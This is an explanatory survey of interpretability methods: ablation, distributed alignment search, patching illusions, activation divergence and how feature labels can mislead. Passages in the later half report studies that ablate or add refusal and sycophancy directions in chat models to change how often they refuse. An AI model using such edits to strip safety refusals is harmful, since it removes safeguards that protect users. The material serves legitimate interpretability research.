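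If a concept has two values, the mean lies between them, where there may be no ordinary texts. A value taken from another text is always one that the model has produced, but it may not fit the rest of the activation, as with −0.7 next to 1. It also carries over that text's value of the concept. When the concept is present in half the texts, the replacement therefore leaves it unchanged about half the time, and a model that depends on it completely may still behave normally in those cases.

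### A second copy

Deletion can fail to change anything even if it removes every trace of a concept from one place. Suppose a concept c is either 1 or −1, and a network stores it twice, as a = c and b = c. A later layer computes

y = a + b × max(0, 1 − |a|).

When a is 1 or −1, the second term is zero, so the output depends only on a. When a is missing, the second term supplies b instead. The table shows the output for c = 1.

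| Edit | a | b | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete a | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Delete b | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Delete both | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Replace a with −1 | −1 | 1 | −1 |

A researcher who deleted only a would conclude that the network does not need a, although every ordinary output comes from it. Deleting both copies corrects this mistake. So does replacing a with its value from a text where c = −1, because that value does not switch on the second copy. Mean ablation would not help if c is equally often 1 and −1, because the mean is then 0, the same value that deletion gives.

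This is self-repair, in which a later part of the network changes what it does to make up for a loss. Simple redundancy can also leave the output unchanged. If the output were the sign of a + b, where a and b are copies of the same value, deleting one would change nothing, even though both had been contributing all along. To tell the two cases apart, we have to measure b's contribution before and after deleting a. In self-repair, it goes from 0 to 1.

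Language models can partly compensate for the loss of whole components. McGrath and colleagues reported in 2023 that after they deleted one attention layer (a part that moves information between tokens), a later one partly compensated, even in models trained without randomly switching parts off. Rushing and Nanda found in 2024 that several families of models also compensated for the loss of smaller attention components, though incompletely and by amounts that varied between texts. Part of the compensation came from the normalisation before the output, which rescales whatever remains. These experiments deleted components rather than concept directions, so they don't show how often compensation hides the use of a concept.

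Elazar and colleagues came closer to testing this for concepts. They deleted part-of-speech information from one layer of BERT and trained new probes on the layers after it. When the word was visible and the deletion was in one of the first seven layers, the later probes lost only 6 to 13 percentage points of accuracy. The later layers might have recomputed the tags from the word's identity, or from traces that INLP could not remove. They may also do this when nothing has been deleted, in which case the recovery would not be a response to the deletion.

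One answer is to delete the concept at every layer, which Belrose and colleagues call concept scrubbing. They fit LEACE one layer at a time, using the activations that result from editing the earlier layers. Fitting it to every layer of the unedited model at once could fail, because each deletion changes the activations that later layers receive.

Scrubbing part-of-speech information from LLaMA-7B's internal representations raised its prediction loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte, while deleting random directions left it at 0.69. An older method, which does not preserve the representations' mean or account for correlations between their coordinates, raised the loss to 3.24. Belrose and colleagues conclude that the older method did more unrelated damage and would have exaggerated how much the model depends on parts of speech.

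LEACE may have the same problem in some models. In Pythia-6.9B, scrubbing raised the loss from 0.64 to 3.57. Predicting each token from its overall frequency, without using the context, gives a loss of 2.66. A model that had lost only part-of-speech information could still use the topic and the preceding words, so it should not do worse than that. The loss rose above this baseline in three of the four Pythia models, but in none of the three LLaMA models. Deleting a concept everywhere makes a hidden copy less likely, but the damage from many small edits can add up.

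### Detecting, steering and silencing

In 2026, an independent researcher compared using the same direction to detect a behaviour, to steer it, and to "silence" it by directional ablation at every token. The tests covered refusal and sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in four model families, with directions from a mean difference and from a logistic probe, a common type of linear probe.

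For sycophancy in Llama-3, both directions detected the behaviour and could steer it. Deleting the mean difference reduced sycophancy, but deleting the probe's direction had no clear effect. The two-coordinate example suggests why, since deleting the best detector there left 62% of the distance between the class means. A researcher who had only the probe might have concluded that the model does not represent sycophancy along any direction.

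The mean difference did worse for refusal in Gemma-2, where deleting it raised the refusal rate by 3 percentage points, while deleting the probe's direction lowered it. The researcher's explanation is that a mean difference also includes anything else that differs between the two sets of examples. For example, later layers might read refusal from an activation's first coordinate, while the second coordinate reflects formality. If the refused requests were also more formal, the mean difference might be (1, 3), which points mostly along formality. Deleting it would turn an activation of (1, 0) into (0.9, −0.3), so the later layers would still receive nine tenths of the refusal signal. The direction can still detect refusal in similar examples, and pushing activations far enough along it will still cause refusals.

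The researcher looked for such confounds by finding the direction along which activations varied most within each class, removing it, and computing the mean difference again. In the example, if formality varies most, the new difference is (1, 0), and its cosine with the old one is 0.32. In Gemma-2 the cosine was 0.54, and deleting the recomputed direction lowered refusals by 17 points. For sycophancy in Llama-3 the cosine was 1.00, which is consistent with the success of the plain mean difference.

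The researcher proposed using the plain mean difference when this cosine is at least 0.80 and the recomputed one otherwise. This rule reportedly gave the right choice in all 22 cases, including five where no direction worked. But the researcher took the threshold from a gap between 0.55 and 0.92 in the same data, so the result does not show that the rule would work on new models or behaviours. One person did the study, which covered only two behaviours, and the reported results are not fully consistent. The researcher reports that every direction detected its behaviour with an AUROC of at least 0.91, but lists 0.49 for the mean difference in Mistral.

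Under the rule, a clear drop in the behaviour also counts as proof that the model was using the direction. But the INLP results showed that a drop can come from unrelated damage, so it must be compared with the effects of other deletions of similar size. In the five cases without a working direction, the model may have had no linear representation of the behaviour at that layer, or, as the researcher also suggests, later layers may have restored what the deletion removed.

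## Can patching create a route that the model does not normally use?

An interchange intervention replaces part of an activation with a value that the model produced on another input, but that value may not fit the rest of the activation. The later layers can then give the output that a researcher predicted by a route they don't use on ordinary text.

### How distributed alignment search works

Distributed alignment search (DAS) learns which part of an activation to swap. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* introduces DAS using the small network from an earlier example, which outputs "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. The hypothesis is that the network stores each input separately and then checks whether both are 1.

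The network computes two hidden values by rotating its inputs by 20°, and it outputs "true" if the hidden values sum to more than 1.8. The inputs (0, 1) give the hidden values (−0.34, 0.94), and the inputs (1, 1) give (0.60, 1.28). Copying 0.60 into the run on (0, 1) raises the sum to only 1.54, so the output stays "false". The output should have changed to "true" if the first hidden value stored the first input, but each hidden value mixes both inputs.

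Rotating the hidden values back by 20° undoes the mixing and gives (0, 1) and (1, 1). Replacing only the first coordinate then turns (0, 1) into (1, 1). Rotating forward again gives (0.60, 1.28), and the network outputs "true", as the hypothesis predicts.

In a real model nobody knows the right rotation in advance, so DAS learns a matrix R. The edited activation is

ĥ = R⁻¹((I − D)R h_base + D R h_source).

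The matrix D has ones on its diagonal for the coordinates to swap and zeros everywhere else. For a single coordinate, this is the interchange along a direction from the table of edits at the start. To train R, researchers run the hypothesised algorithm on many pairs of inputs, make the same swap in the algorithm, and record the output c that it then gives. Gradient descent adjusts R, with the model's own weights frozen, to minimise

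−(1/N) Σ log p(c | base input, ĥ),

which makes the model as likely as possible to give those outputs. The researchers then test R on new pairs. The share of swaps after which the model gives the predicted output is the interchange intervention accuracy.

This score should be compared with a baseline, because an edit that does nothing already scores about 50% if half of the swaps should leave the output unchanged. In the paper's experiments, DAS reached 100% on two tasks, one about whether pairs of objects match and one about whether one sentence follows from another. In the second task, however, the learned subspace turned out to hold the identities of two words, not the relation between them.

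The training target and the score in DAS both depend only on the model's output, so neither favors the route that the model normally uses over another that gives the same answers.

### A unit that is always zero

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) uses a toy network to show how patching can create a route that the model does not normally use. An input x gives the three hidden values (x, 0, x), and the output is their sum with weights (0, 2, 1), so the network returns x. Only the third unit carries the input to the output, because the first has a weight of zero and the second, despite its large weight, is zero on every input.

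Suppose we patch from x = 5 into x = 1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) in the source run and (1, 0, 1) in the base run.

| Part replaced | Hidden values after the patch | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Third unit | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First unit | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Second unit | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| First and second units | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |

In the last row, the projections of the two activations on the direction are 5/√2 and 1/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 times the direction, which is (2, 2, 0). The second unit is now 2, a value that no input produces, and with a weight of 2 it adds 4 to the output. The third unit is still 1, so the total is 5.

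The same thing happens for every pair of inputs, so a researcher who tested whether this direction stores x would get an interchange intervention accuracy of 100%, the same as for the third unit. Yet completely replacing both of the first two units has no effect.

Patching along the mixed direction works because the first unit differs between the inputs and the second is connected to the output. Makelov and colleagues call the first direction causally disconnected and the second dormant. If the mixed direction is (cos α, sin α, 0), the patch changes the second unit by 4 cos α sin α, which is largest at 45°, when the two parts are equal. DAS can find such a mixture with no sign of a problem, because patching along it produces the right outputs.

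### Swapping names in GPT-2 Small

Makelov and colleagues looked for this effect in a real language model, OpenAI's GPT-2 Small from 2019. They used sentences such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", which should continue with "Mary". Wang and colleagues had already traced how the model completes such sentences. Certain attention heads (the parallel units of an attention layer) in layers 7 and 8 write into the residual stream whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in later layers use this signal to copy the other name.

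The MLP of layer 8, which processes each token position separately, lies between the two groups of heads. Wang and colleagues found that it contributes little to the task. The MLP computes 3,072 hidden values, which a matrix then reduces to the 768 numbers that the MLP adds to the residual stream. At least 2,304 dimensions of the hidden activation therefore have no effect on anything later. These dimensions form the matrix's null space, and the dimensions at right angles to them form its row space.

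Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction in the MLP's hidden activation and another in the residual stream after layer 8. They tested both on new names, objects, places and sentence patterns, using pairs of sentences that differed only in the order of the first two names. A patch succeeds if it makes the model predict the repeated name. They also measured how much each patch reduced the logit of the correct name minus the logit of the repeated name. A reduction of 0% means the patch had no effect, and a reduction above 100% means the model favours the repeated name on average.

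| Part patched | Reduction in logit gap | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Full MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its row-space part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its null-space part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Full residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Learned residual-stream direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |

A larger reduction means the patch had more effect. In the conference version of the paper, which has the same title, Makelov, Lange and colleagues (2024) describe the measure backwards in their caption for these results.

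The MLP behaved like the toy network. Patching the whole activation slightly strengthened the right answer, while patching one direction within it removed almost half of the gap. For a sentence with the average gap of about 3.5, that lowers the odds in favour of the right name from 33:1 to about 6:1. Only the row-space part of the direction could affect the output, and it distinguished the two name orders poorly, whereas the null-space part distinguished them well. The patch made the MLP's output depend strongly on the order of the names, which it had hardly done before.

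Makelov and colleagues also trained a direction in the hidden activation of an MLP with random weights, then added the resulting change in its output to the output of the real MLP. This reduced the logit gap more than the direction in the trained MLP did. A random MLP has learned nothing about names, so its position between the two groups of heads must be enough to produce the effect. Any MLP in such a position receives the signal through the residual stream and can write to the direction that the later heads read. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect misleading directions in most MLPs that lie between a part that writes a concept and a part that reads it.

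The evidence that the model normally uses the residual-stream direction is much stronger. Makelov and colleagues removed the part of the direction that the name-copying heads cannot read, and patching along the rest still flipped 63.1% of predictions. The direction also had a cosine of 0.78 with the direction that those heads' attention is most sensitive to, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Among the earlier parts of the model, only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified wrote different values to it for the two name orders. The residual stream is also easier to trust because everything computed earlier at that token position has to pass through it, whereas the signal can bypass an MLP.

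### Editing a fact where the model does not store it

A model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris". Rank-one editing, proposed by Meng and colleagues in 2022 in a method called ROME, makes it say "Rome" by permanently changing the output matrix W of one MLP to

W′ = W + abᵀ.

For a hidden activation x, the edited layer adds (b·x)a to its usual output. The product b·x is large when x represents the Eiffel Tower, and a pushes the residual stream towards "Rome". Patching along a direction v similarly adds (p_source − p_base)Wv. In both cases, the layer's output changes by a fixed vector multiplied by a number computed from the hidden activation.

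Reading and writing can therefore depend on different parts of the space, as they do in the toy network. The null-space part of the activation can indicate that the text is about the Eiffel Tower even if the layer normally doesn't use that information. A rank-one edit connects this part to a vector that changes the answer. The edit works even if the layer never stored the tower's location.

This could explain a result that Hase and colleagues reported in 2023. They found that rank-one edits to a fact worked even in layers that did not appear to store it, although one would expect edits to work best in the layers where patching had located the fact.

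Makelov and colleagues tested the explanation in GPT-2 XL, a larger model with 1.5 billion parameters. For each ROME edit, they looked for a similar edit along a single direction of the hidden activation. This edit replaces the activation x with x − (v·x)v, which is directional ablation except that v can have any length. In layers 20 to 35, the two edits closely matched. Each edit's score was the rise in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible rise. When they removed the null-space part of v, the scores fell below 0.001.

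They also trained DAS directions to swap facts directly, using 40 pairs across eight kinds of relation, such as where a landmark is. Patching along these directions usually changed the answer, but patching the full MLP or patching along only the row-space part of each direction did not.

A fact edit can open a new route without being faulty, because its purpose is to change the model. But its success doesn't show that the layer stored the fact. The results don't show that the layer didn't store it either, because a layer that does store a fact also has a null space, and an edit there could work in the same way. The score also covers only the edited statement, not whether the model's answers change on things that follow from the new fact.

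### Is a null-space component a warning sign?

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) accept most of the measurements but reject the word "illusion". Several of them had developed DAS, and Geiger is also an author of the conference version of the paper they criticise.

Their main objection is to the test that removes the null-space part of a direction and checks whether the patch still works. They apply it to the toy network's third unit, (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees is the correct direction. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the row space is the line through (0, 2, 1), and the part of (0, 0, 1) that lies along it is (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching from 5 into 1 with this part alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so by this test four fifths of the correct direction's effect is an illusion.

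The figure of 1.8 comes from leaving the row-space part at its length of 0.45, but the patching formula assumes a direction of length one. With that length, the hidden values become (1, 1.6, 1.8) and the output is 5. Wu and colleagues note that Makelov and colleagues' code rescales the vector. They state that rescaling makes the apparent illusion larger, but in this example it removes the illusion.

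But rescaling doesn't fix the test in the toy network. The misleading direction is (1, 1, 0)/√2, and its row-space part also lies along (0, 2, 1), so it also gives an output of 5. Without rescaling, it gives 2.6, which is closer to 5 than the correct direction's 1.8, so neither version of the test identifies the misleading direction. In GPT-2 Small, the row space has 768 dimensions instead of one, so the test can at least distinguish between directions.

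Wu and colleagues also argue that null-space components are normal. The earlier layers determine how activations vary, and this variation can include dimensions that the next matrix maps to zero. In the toy network, real inputs move the activation along (1, 0, 1). Half of this vector's squared length lies in a unit with no effect, so a direction that describes the variation correctly must include that unit.

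The objection weakens the null-space test, but other evidence that the MLP direction is misleading doesn't depend on that test. Patching the full MLP had the opposite effect from patching the direction, and a random MLP worked at least as well as the trained one.

The two groups also disagree about how to interpret the flip rate of 4.2%. Wu and colleagues regard it as a failure to find any structure, because GPT-2 Small solves over 90% of the sentences and DAS had reached about 85% in their earlier study of Alpaca, another language model. They repeated the experiment and got almost the same numbers, 70% for the residual stream and 4% for the MLP. By the standard measure, the DAS result for the MLP was correctly negative, so a careful researcher would not have claimed to have found the concept there.

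Wu and colleagues add that the logit measure can exaggerate a patch's effect. If a patch lowers the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, and the other name takes up the rest, the gap shrinks by half but the prediction stays the same. Percentages can mislead in this way, but here the average gap was 3.5 and the patch removed a substantial part of it. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that several parts of a model usually share a task, so one part can matter without being able to flip the answer alone. Wu and colleagues' results support this, since each attention head in layer 8 scored 0% by itself, including the two that Wang and colleagues had identified as carrying the signal. A low score for one component is therefore weak evidence that it plays no part.

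A high score does not rule out the problem either, because patching a dormant route in the toy network scored 100%. A careful researcher would have doubted the result in this case because it scored only 4.2%, but could be misled by a dormant route with a stronger effect.

Wu and colleagues' criticism of the factual experiment is more damaging. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. This can support only the hypothesis that the model returns the source's answer, and many directions could produce that result by overfitting. The experiment with names avoids this problem because it tested its direction on new sentences.

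The remaining disagreement is partly about description. In the toy network, the directions (1, 1, 0)/√2 and (1, −1, 0)/√2 contribute x and −x to the output, and the third unit contributes another x. Wu and colleagues therefore say that the network copies its input by two routes, as x − x + x, and that patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 reveals one of them. Makelov and colleagues concede that a rotation of the hidden layer exchanges the roles of the two routes, so we cannot tell from the toy network alone which one is real.

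For GPT-2 Small, Makelov and colleagues prefer the simpler account, in which the MLP takes no part in the task. The alternative would require nearly every MLP between the two groups of heads to make strong contributions that almost exactly cancel. The random MLP result makes the simpler account even more plausible. But their argument relies on MLPs and attention heads being the right units for an explanation, and they acknowledge that they have no general definition of a true explanation.

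### Leaving the natural distribution

The activation (3, 2, 1) is an off-distribution state because no input to the toy network produces it. But patching the third unit also creates an off-distribution state, (1, 0, 5). *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* studies how often interventions create such states and when they matter.

A short proof shows that patched activations outside the natural range are hard to avoid. Suppose the natural activations for a class fill a disc of radius 1 around the origin. If the source is at (1, 0) and the base is at (0, 1), replacing the base's first coordinate with the source's gives (1, 1), which is √2 ≈ 1.41 from the centre and therefore outside the disc. Rotating the axes first, as DAS does, would not help, because a disc is the same shape in every direction. The paper extends the proof to other shapes and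 finds that, among convex ones, only boxes with sides parallel to the axes keep every such swap inside, because their coordinates can vary independently.

The researchers also compared natural and edited activations in language models for three methods: adding a mean difference, replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction, and using a version of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to swap. They used the earth mover's distance, which measures how far, on average, the points in one set must move to match another set. For every method, the edited activations were further from the natural ones than two sets of natural activations were from each other. The researchers note that this divergence does not establish that conclusions drawn with these methods are wrong.

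According to the paper, divergence is harmless when it lies in dimensions that don't affect the later computation. The patched activation (1, 0, 5) is an example, because the output ignores the mismatched first unit. Divergence can also be harmless when the later layers use only the sign of a value and the patch changes its size but not its sign. But whether a divergence is harmless depends on what the researcher is claiming, because a change that doesn't affect the final output may still alter a layer in between, which would matter to a researcher studying that layer.

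The paper calls divergence pernicious when it activates a hidden route or prepares a change that appears only in other contexts. Its example uses the simplest edit, adding a mean difference. A network receives four values, h₁ to h₄, and computes three units:

- 0.75h₁ + 0.25h₂ + 0.5h₄ − 0.5
- h₂ − 0.5
- h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄

The model replaces negative results with zero, then assigns the input to class A if any unit is above zero and to class B otherwise. The mean of the two A activations minus the mean of the two B activations is (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5).

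| Activation | Three units | Class |
|---|---|---|
| A: (1, 0, 1, 0) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |
| A: (0, 1, 1, 0) | 0, 0.5, 0 | A |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 0) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| B: (0, 0, 1, 1) | 0, 0, 0 | B |
| First B plus mean difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5) | 0, 0, 0.5 | A |
| Second B plus mean difference: (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0.5) | 0.25, 0, 0 | A |

The edit changes both B activations to A, as intended, but it changes the first one entirely through the third unit, which is inactive on all four natural activations. An experimenter who checked only the class would count both edits as equally good evidence about how the network recognises A.

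To check whether divergence is responsible, the researchers move the first edited activation to the nearest point between the two natural A activations. The third unit then becomes inactive and the class returns to B. The check is imperfect because the nearest point, (0.5, 0.5, 1, 0), is not a natural activation either. It is the average of the two A activations, but no input produces it, and the network assigns it to B.

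The same edit can also have a delayed effect. The paper adds a context value to the network and a third class, C. When the context value is low, the edited activation still gives A. When it is 1, the edited activation gives C, although none of the four natural activations do. Testing the edit only at low context values would miss this, and no experiment can cover every context.

### Training edits to stay close to real activations

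The paper's remedy is to penalise divergence while DAS is learning which directions to swap. For each swap, the researchers collect natural activations in which the algorithm's variables already have the values that the edited activation should have. They average these to get a target t, and add to the training loss a multiple of

½‖ĥ − t‖² − ½cos(ĥ, t),

which is smallest when the edited activation is close to the target and points the same way.

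On an arithmetic-style comparison task with a 7-billion-parameter language model, a small penalty reduced the divergence without lowering the interchange intervention accuracy. The result was clearer on a synthetic task with ten classes. Training on a version of the penalty alone, with no reward for the right output, reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007 while accuracy stayed above 99%. The directions it found also worked better on classes left out of training. Runs with lower divergence tended to have higher accuracy on those classes, so the penalty may help DAS find directions that generalize better.

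When we patch from 5 into 1 in the toy network, the target is (5, 0, 5), the natural activation for an input of 5. The misleading patch, (3, 2, 1), is 4.9 away from the target, and the patch to the third unit, (1, 0, 5), is 4 away, so the penalty is almost as large for a harmless mismatch as for a harmful one. The penalty would be lowest for the direction (1, 0, 1)/√2, which reproduces the target exactly. That direction avoids the dormant unit but includes the first unit, which the output never uses.

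The researchers acknowledge that their penalty doesn't distinguish harmful from harmless divergence, and that reducing divergence doesn't guarantee that the edit avoids activating hidden routes. The penalty's target is also a weakness because it is an average. In the example with classes A and B, a penalty that pulled edited activations towards the average A activation would pull them towards a point that the network classifies as B.

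### When the map is too flexible

DAS uses a rotation, so it can only find concepts that lie along straight directions. A flexible non-linear map could replace the rotation, but Sutter and colleagues argued in 2025 that, under certain assumptions, a sufficiently powerful non-linear map can align any algorithm with a neural network. We would then learn little about the network from a high interchange intervention accuracy.

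Suppose a network stores two inputs, P and Q, each 0 or 1, as the activation (P, Q). It outputs "true" if their sum is above 1.5, which happens only when both are 1. A researcher proposes a more roundabout algorithm. It first computes V, which is 1 if the inputs differ and 0 if they match, and then outputs "true" if P is 1 and V is 0. This algorithm always gives the right answer, but nothing in the network computes V.

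A non-linear map can make it look as if the network represents V. The map leaves (0, 0) and (0, 1) unchanged and swaps (1, 0) with (1, 1), so that the second coordinate equals V. Take the base (1, 0), which the map sends to (1, 1), and the source (0, 0), which it leaves unchanged. Replacing the base's V with the source's gives (1, 0), and mapping back gives the activation (1, 1). The network then outputs "true", matching the algorithm's output under the same intervention. The outputs match for all 16 pairs of base and source, so the interchange intervention accuracy is 100%.

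No single direction can do this. With the base (1, 0), the sources (0, 0) and (1, 1) both have V = 0, so each swap would have to raise the sum by more than 0.5. Because the edit is linear, the source (0, 1) would then raise it by those two amounts combined. But that source has V = 1, so the output should stay "false". The non-linear map avoids the contradiction because it itself computes whether the inputs differ, which the network never does.

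Restricting patches to activations that real inputs produce would not expose the problem, since every patch in this example already ends at one of those four activations. Allowing only rotations rules the problem out, but it also prevents DAS from finding concepts that a network actually stores non-linearly. Csordás and colleagues reported in 2024 that recurrent networks learn to store sequences this way.

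## Does the edited feature carry the concept on its label?

A patch can act through a route the model normally uses and still change a different concept from the one the researcher had in mind. In that case, the direction controls the behaviour but has the wrong label.

*Causal Sufficiency Without Semantic Alignment* used distributed alignment search (DAS) on three language models that had to check arithmetic. The search found a subspace that seemed to represent "arithmetic truth", because editing it could correct the models' wrong verdicts. On new examples, a probe trained to predict the model's own verdict was always right, while one trained to predict the true answer did no better than chance, so the subspace contained the verdict the model was about to give rather than whether the arithmetic was correct.

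### When the verdict and the truth coincide

Suppose a model correctly judges 90 of 100 equations. The labels "this equation is true" and "the model will accept this equation" agree on those 90 and differ on the other ten. If a researcher trains DAS only on the 90, nothing in the training favours one label over the other. The researcher can tell the two apart only by using the ten misjudged equations. For example, if the model accepts 47 + 38 = 95, a direction for truth should give "false", while a direction for the model's verdict should give "true".

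Correcting wrong verdicts doesn't distinguish between the labels either. There are only two possible verdicts, so flipping a wrong one makes it right. The researcher knows which equations the model got wrong and chooses a source that will flip the answer. The same kind of swap could make a right verdict wrong.

The probe's chance-level score on the true answer also depends on the test examples. If a model's verdicts are 90% accurate, a probe that detects the verdict can predict the truth with 90% accuracy. A score at chance therefore implies that the verdicts in the test set did not predict the truth, as would happen if half of them were wrong. The perfect score on the verdict is also more impressive if the model gave both verdicts often, because a probe can easily predict an answer that never changes.

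The models' answers improved when the researchers had them write out their reasoning first. The improvement came from a route that bypassed the subspace, so the models could evidently get the arithmetic right without it.

Campos, Klassert and Ulges (2026), in *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?*, met the same problem with computer programs. They had two models write programs and then judge whether each one was correct. They trained DAS only on programs for which the model's verdict was right, so the verdict always matched the truth. They then tested whether they could use the learned subspace to detect wrong verdicts on programs in a language not used in training.

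In the later layers of gpt-oss-20b, swapping the subspace produced the intended verdict 91% to 95% of the time, a measure called interchange intervention accuracy. But the subspace's AUROC for telling right verdicts from wrong ones was only 0.52 to 0.58, no better than random subspaces of the same size. Two earlier layers had a better AUROC, 0.56 to 0.68, but swaps there succeeded only 54% to 64% of the time. In the other model, Qwen3-Coder-30B, layers with a swap accuracy of 95% contained useful information about which verdicts were right. A high interchange intervention accuracy therefore doesn't establish whether that information is present.

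The same study shows that a probe for program correctness may instead detect another property, how easy the problem is for the model. In Qwen3-Coder, a correctness probe reached an AUROC of 0.891 reading the model's activation at the end of the problem description, before the model had written any code. A probe that read the activation after the finished program did no better, at 0.886. When Campos and colleagues compared only programs written for the same problem, which holds difficulty constant, the two scores fell to 0.514 and 0.553.

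Lu (2026), in *Diagnosing Correctness Probes under Self-Judgement Confounding*, collected cases in which a model confidently endorsed a wrong answer or rejected a right one. Directions built the usual way, from correct and incorrect answers, often ranked the endorsed wrong answers above the rejected right ones. Lu then estimated separate directions for self-judgement and correctness in four models. In all four, the self-judgement direction transferred between mathematics and factual recall, but the correctness direction did not. Transfer to a new subject is therefore weak evidence that a direction deserves the label "correctness", because a self-judgement direction can transfer too.

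### Harmfulness and refusal

Similarly, a chat model refuses most harmful requests and accepts most harmless ones, so the difference between its mean activations on the two groups could represent harm, refusal or both.

In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished the two concepts using harmless requests that a model refused and harmful ones that it accepted. They compared the model's internal representations of these exceptions with those of ordinary cases at two token positions. At the last token of the user's request, the exceptions on average resembled other requests with the same level of harm. At the last token of the whole prompt, after some formatting tokens, they resembled other requests with the same outcome, refusal or acceptance. In Llama 2, this second pattern appeared only in later layers.

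The researchers took a harmfulness direction from the first position and a refusal direction from the second. At the best layers, adding the harmfulness direction made Llama 3 refuse 94% of harmless requests, and adding the refusal direction made it refuse 100%. An experimenter who counted only refusals could have mistaken one direction for the other.

To separate harmfulness from refusal, Zhao and colleagues added a question to each request, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. If the model now represents a harmless request as harmful, it should answer "Certainly", whereas a greater tendency to refuse should favour "No". Adding the harmfulness direction moved the answers towards "Certainly", and adding the refusal direction left them at "No".

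The correct answer for a harmless request was already "No", so an unchanged answer is weak evidence about the refusal direction. Subtracting that direction is a better test, and it tended to make the models answer "Certainly", meaning that the harmless requests were harmful. If the direction carried a judgement of harm, subtracting it should have made "No" more likely.

The two directions also had a cosine of only about 0.1 in Llama 2, and *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) reports 0.16 for GPT-OSS, a newer model. But the three refusal vectors that Cheng and colleagues compared had cosines almost as low and still worked through nearly the same connections. So the low cosines are much weaker evidence of two concepts than the added question is.

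The harmfulness reading does not always match whether a request is harmful. Zhao and colleagues tested it on harmless requests that the models refused and harmful requests that they accepted. It classified 79% to 100% of the refused harmless requests correctly. For the accepted harmful requests, it was correct 94% of the time in Llama 2, but only 59% in Llama 3 and 55% in Qwen2. Perhaps Llama 3 and Qwen2 accepted many of these requests because they did not represent them as harmful. Those cases would not help distinguish harmfulness from refusal.

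### Labels from inputs, edits on outputs

SAE features usually get their labels from the texts that activate them most strongly, so a label describes a feature's inputs and not necessarily the effect of clamping it.

Arad and colleagues measured the two separately. They first listed the 20 tokens whose scores the feature's direction would raise most if it went straight to the model's final step. The input score is the share of the feature's most activating tokens that are on this list. For the output score, they strongly amplified the feature after the words "In my experience," and looked at the highest-ranked token from the list. If r is its rank, p its probability and V the number of tokens in the vocabulary, the score is the increase in

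(1 − r/V) × p.

If a token rises from almost no probability to become the most likely token, with a probability of 0.8, the output score is about 0.8. The feature that was active on "primary" had an input score of 0.82 and an output score of 0.000005. The feature that produced the sentence about a girl's hair had an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81.

Arad and colleagues scored 100 features from each layer of Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Features in the first half of the layers typically had high input scores and near-zero output scores. Those in the last third typically had near-zero input scores and high output scores. In the layers between, both scores were low. Most features scored close to zero on at least one of the two measures. The few that scored high on both often steered the model towards a neighbouring word, as when a feature for "contact" made it write "lenses".

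Selecting features by output score improved steering. Without a filter, steered continuations of up to 20 tokens contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 words from the feature's list. The average rose to between 1.1 and 1.4 when only features scoring at least 0.9 were used, while random selections of the same size brought no clear gain. Some of this improvement is expected because the filter and the test use the same word list. The higher scores on the AxBench benchmark are more convincing because a judge model rated the text.

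A feature with a low input score may still have a consistent trigger. For example, a feature that makes the model more likely to write "hair" might be active on "her long, dark", even though none of those words would be on its list. A label such as "the next word is probably hair" could fit both its inputs and its effect.

Other features do not fit any single label. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features*, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen (2026) studied a feature in Qwen3-1.7B. The texts that activated it most strongly suggested the label "AI self-disclaimer", meaning a remark that the model is only an AI. Without steering, 87.5% of the model's answers to questions about its identity contained such a disclaimer. Amplifying the feature made disclaimers rarer. At a moderate strength the model adopted the voice of a contemplative philosopher, and at twice that strength the disclaimers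 disappeared.

Only a minority of the philosophical answers were fully coherent, so part of the change may be damage. But moderately suppressing a similar feature in Gemma-2-2B replaced the disclaimer with a voice that spoke as "we", and the text stayed coherent on every measure. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen also screened 50 features in Qwen and found no other switch that left the text coherent. The text had usually deteriorated by the time its style changed, so their results don't show how common such switches are.

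The mismatch comes partly from the strength of the edits. *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), which extracted SAE features from Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet, reports that interesting effects usually required clamping a feature outside the range of values it takes on ordinary text. The edit therefore uses values outside the range in which the researcher labeled the feature. An edit can also have several effects at once. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) found that interventions on features linked to a city's country could change the output along several directions.

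### Splitting, absorption and shifting meanings

A feature may also match only part of its label, because a concept that has one feature in a small SAE can have two or more in a larger one. This is called feature splitting. *A is for Absorption* (2024) studied features for the first letter of a word in SAEs trained on Gemma models. The researchers detected splitting by comparing how well the best single feature and the best two together identified words starting with a given letter. The second feature clearly helped for L but made little difference for N.

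Absorption is harder to notice. Let a be the direction for "starts with L" and b the direction for lions, so that the activation for "lion" is a + b. An SAE is trained to use few features at a time, so instead of representing "lion" with separate features for a and b, it can learn a single "lion" feature with the direction a + b. The general "starts with L" feature is then active on "lamp" and "letter" but not on "lion".

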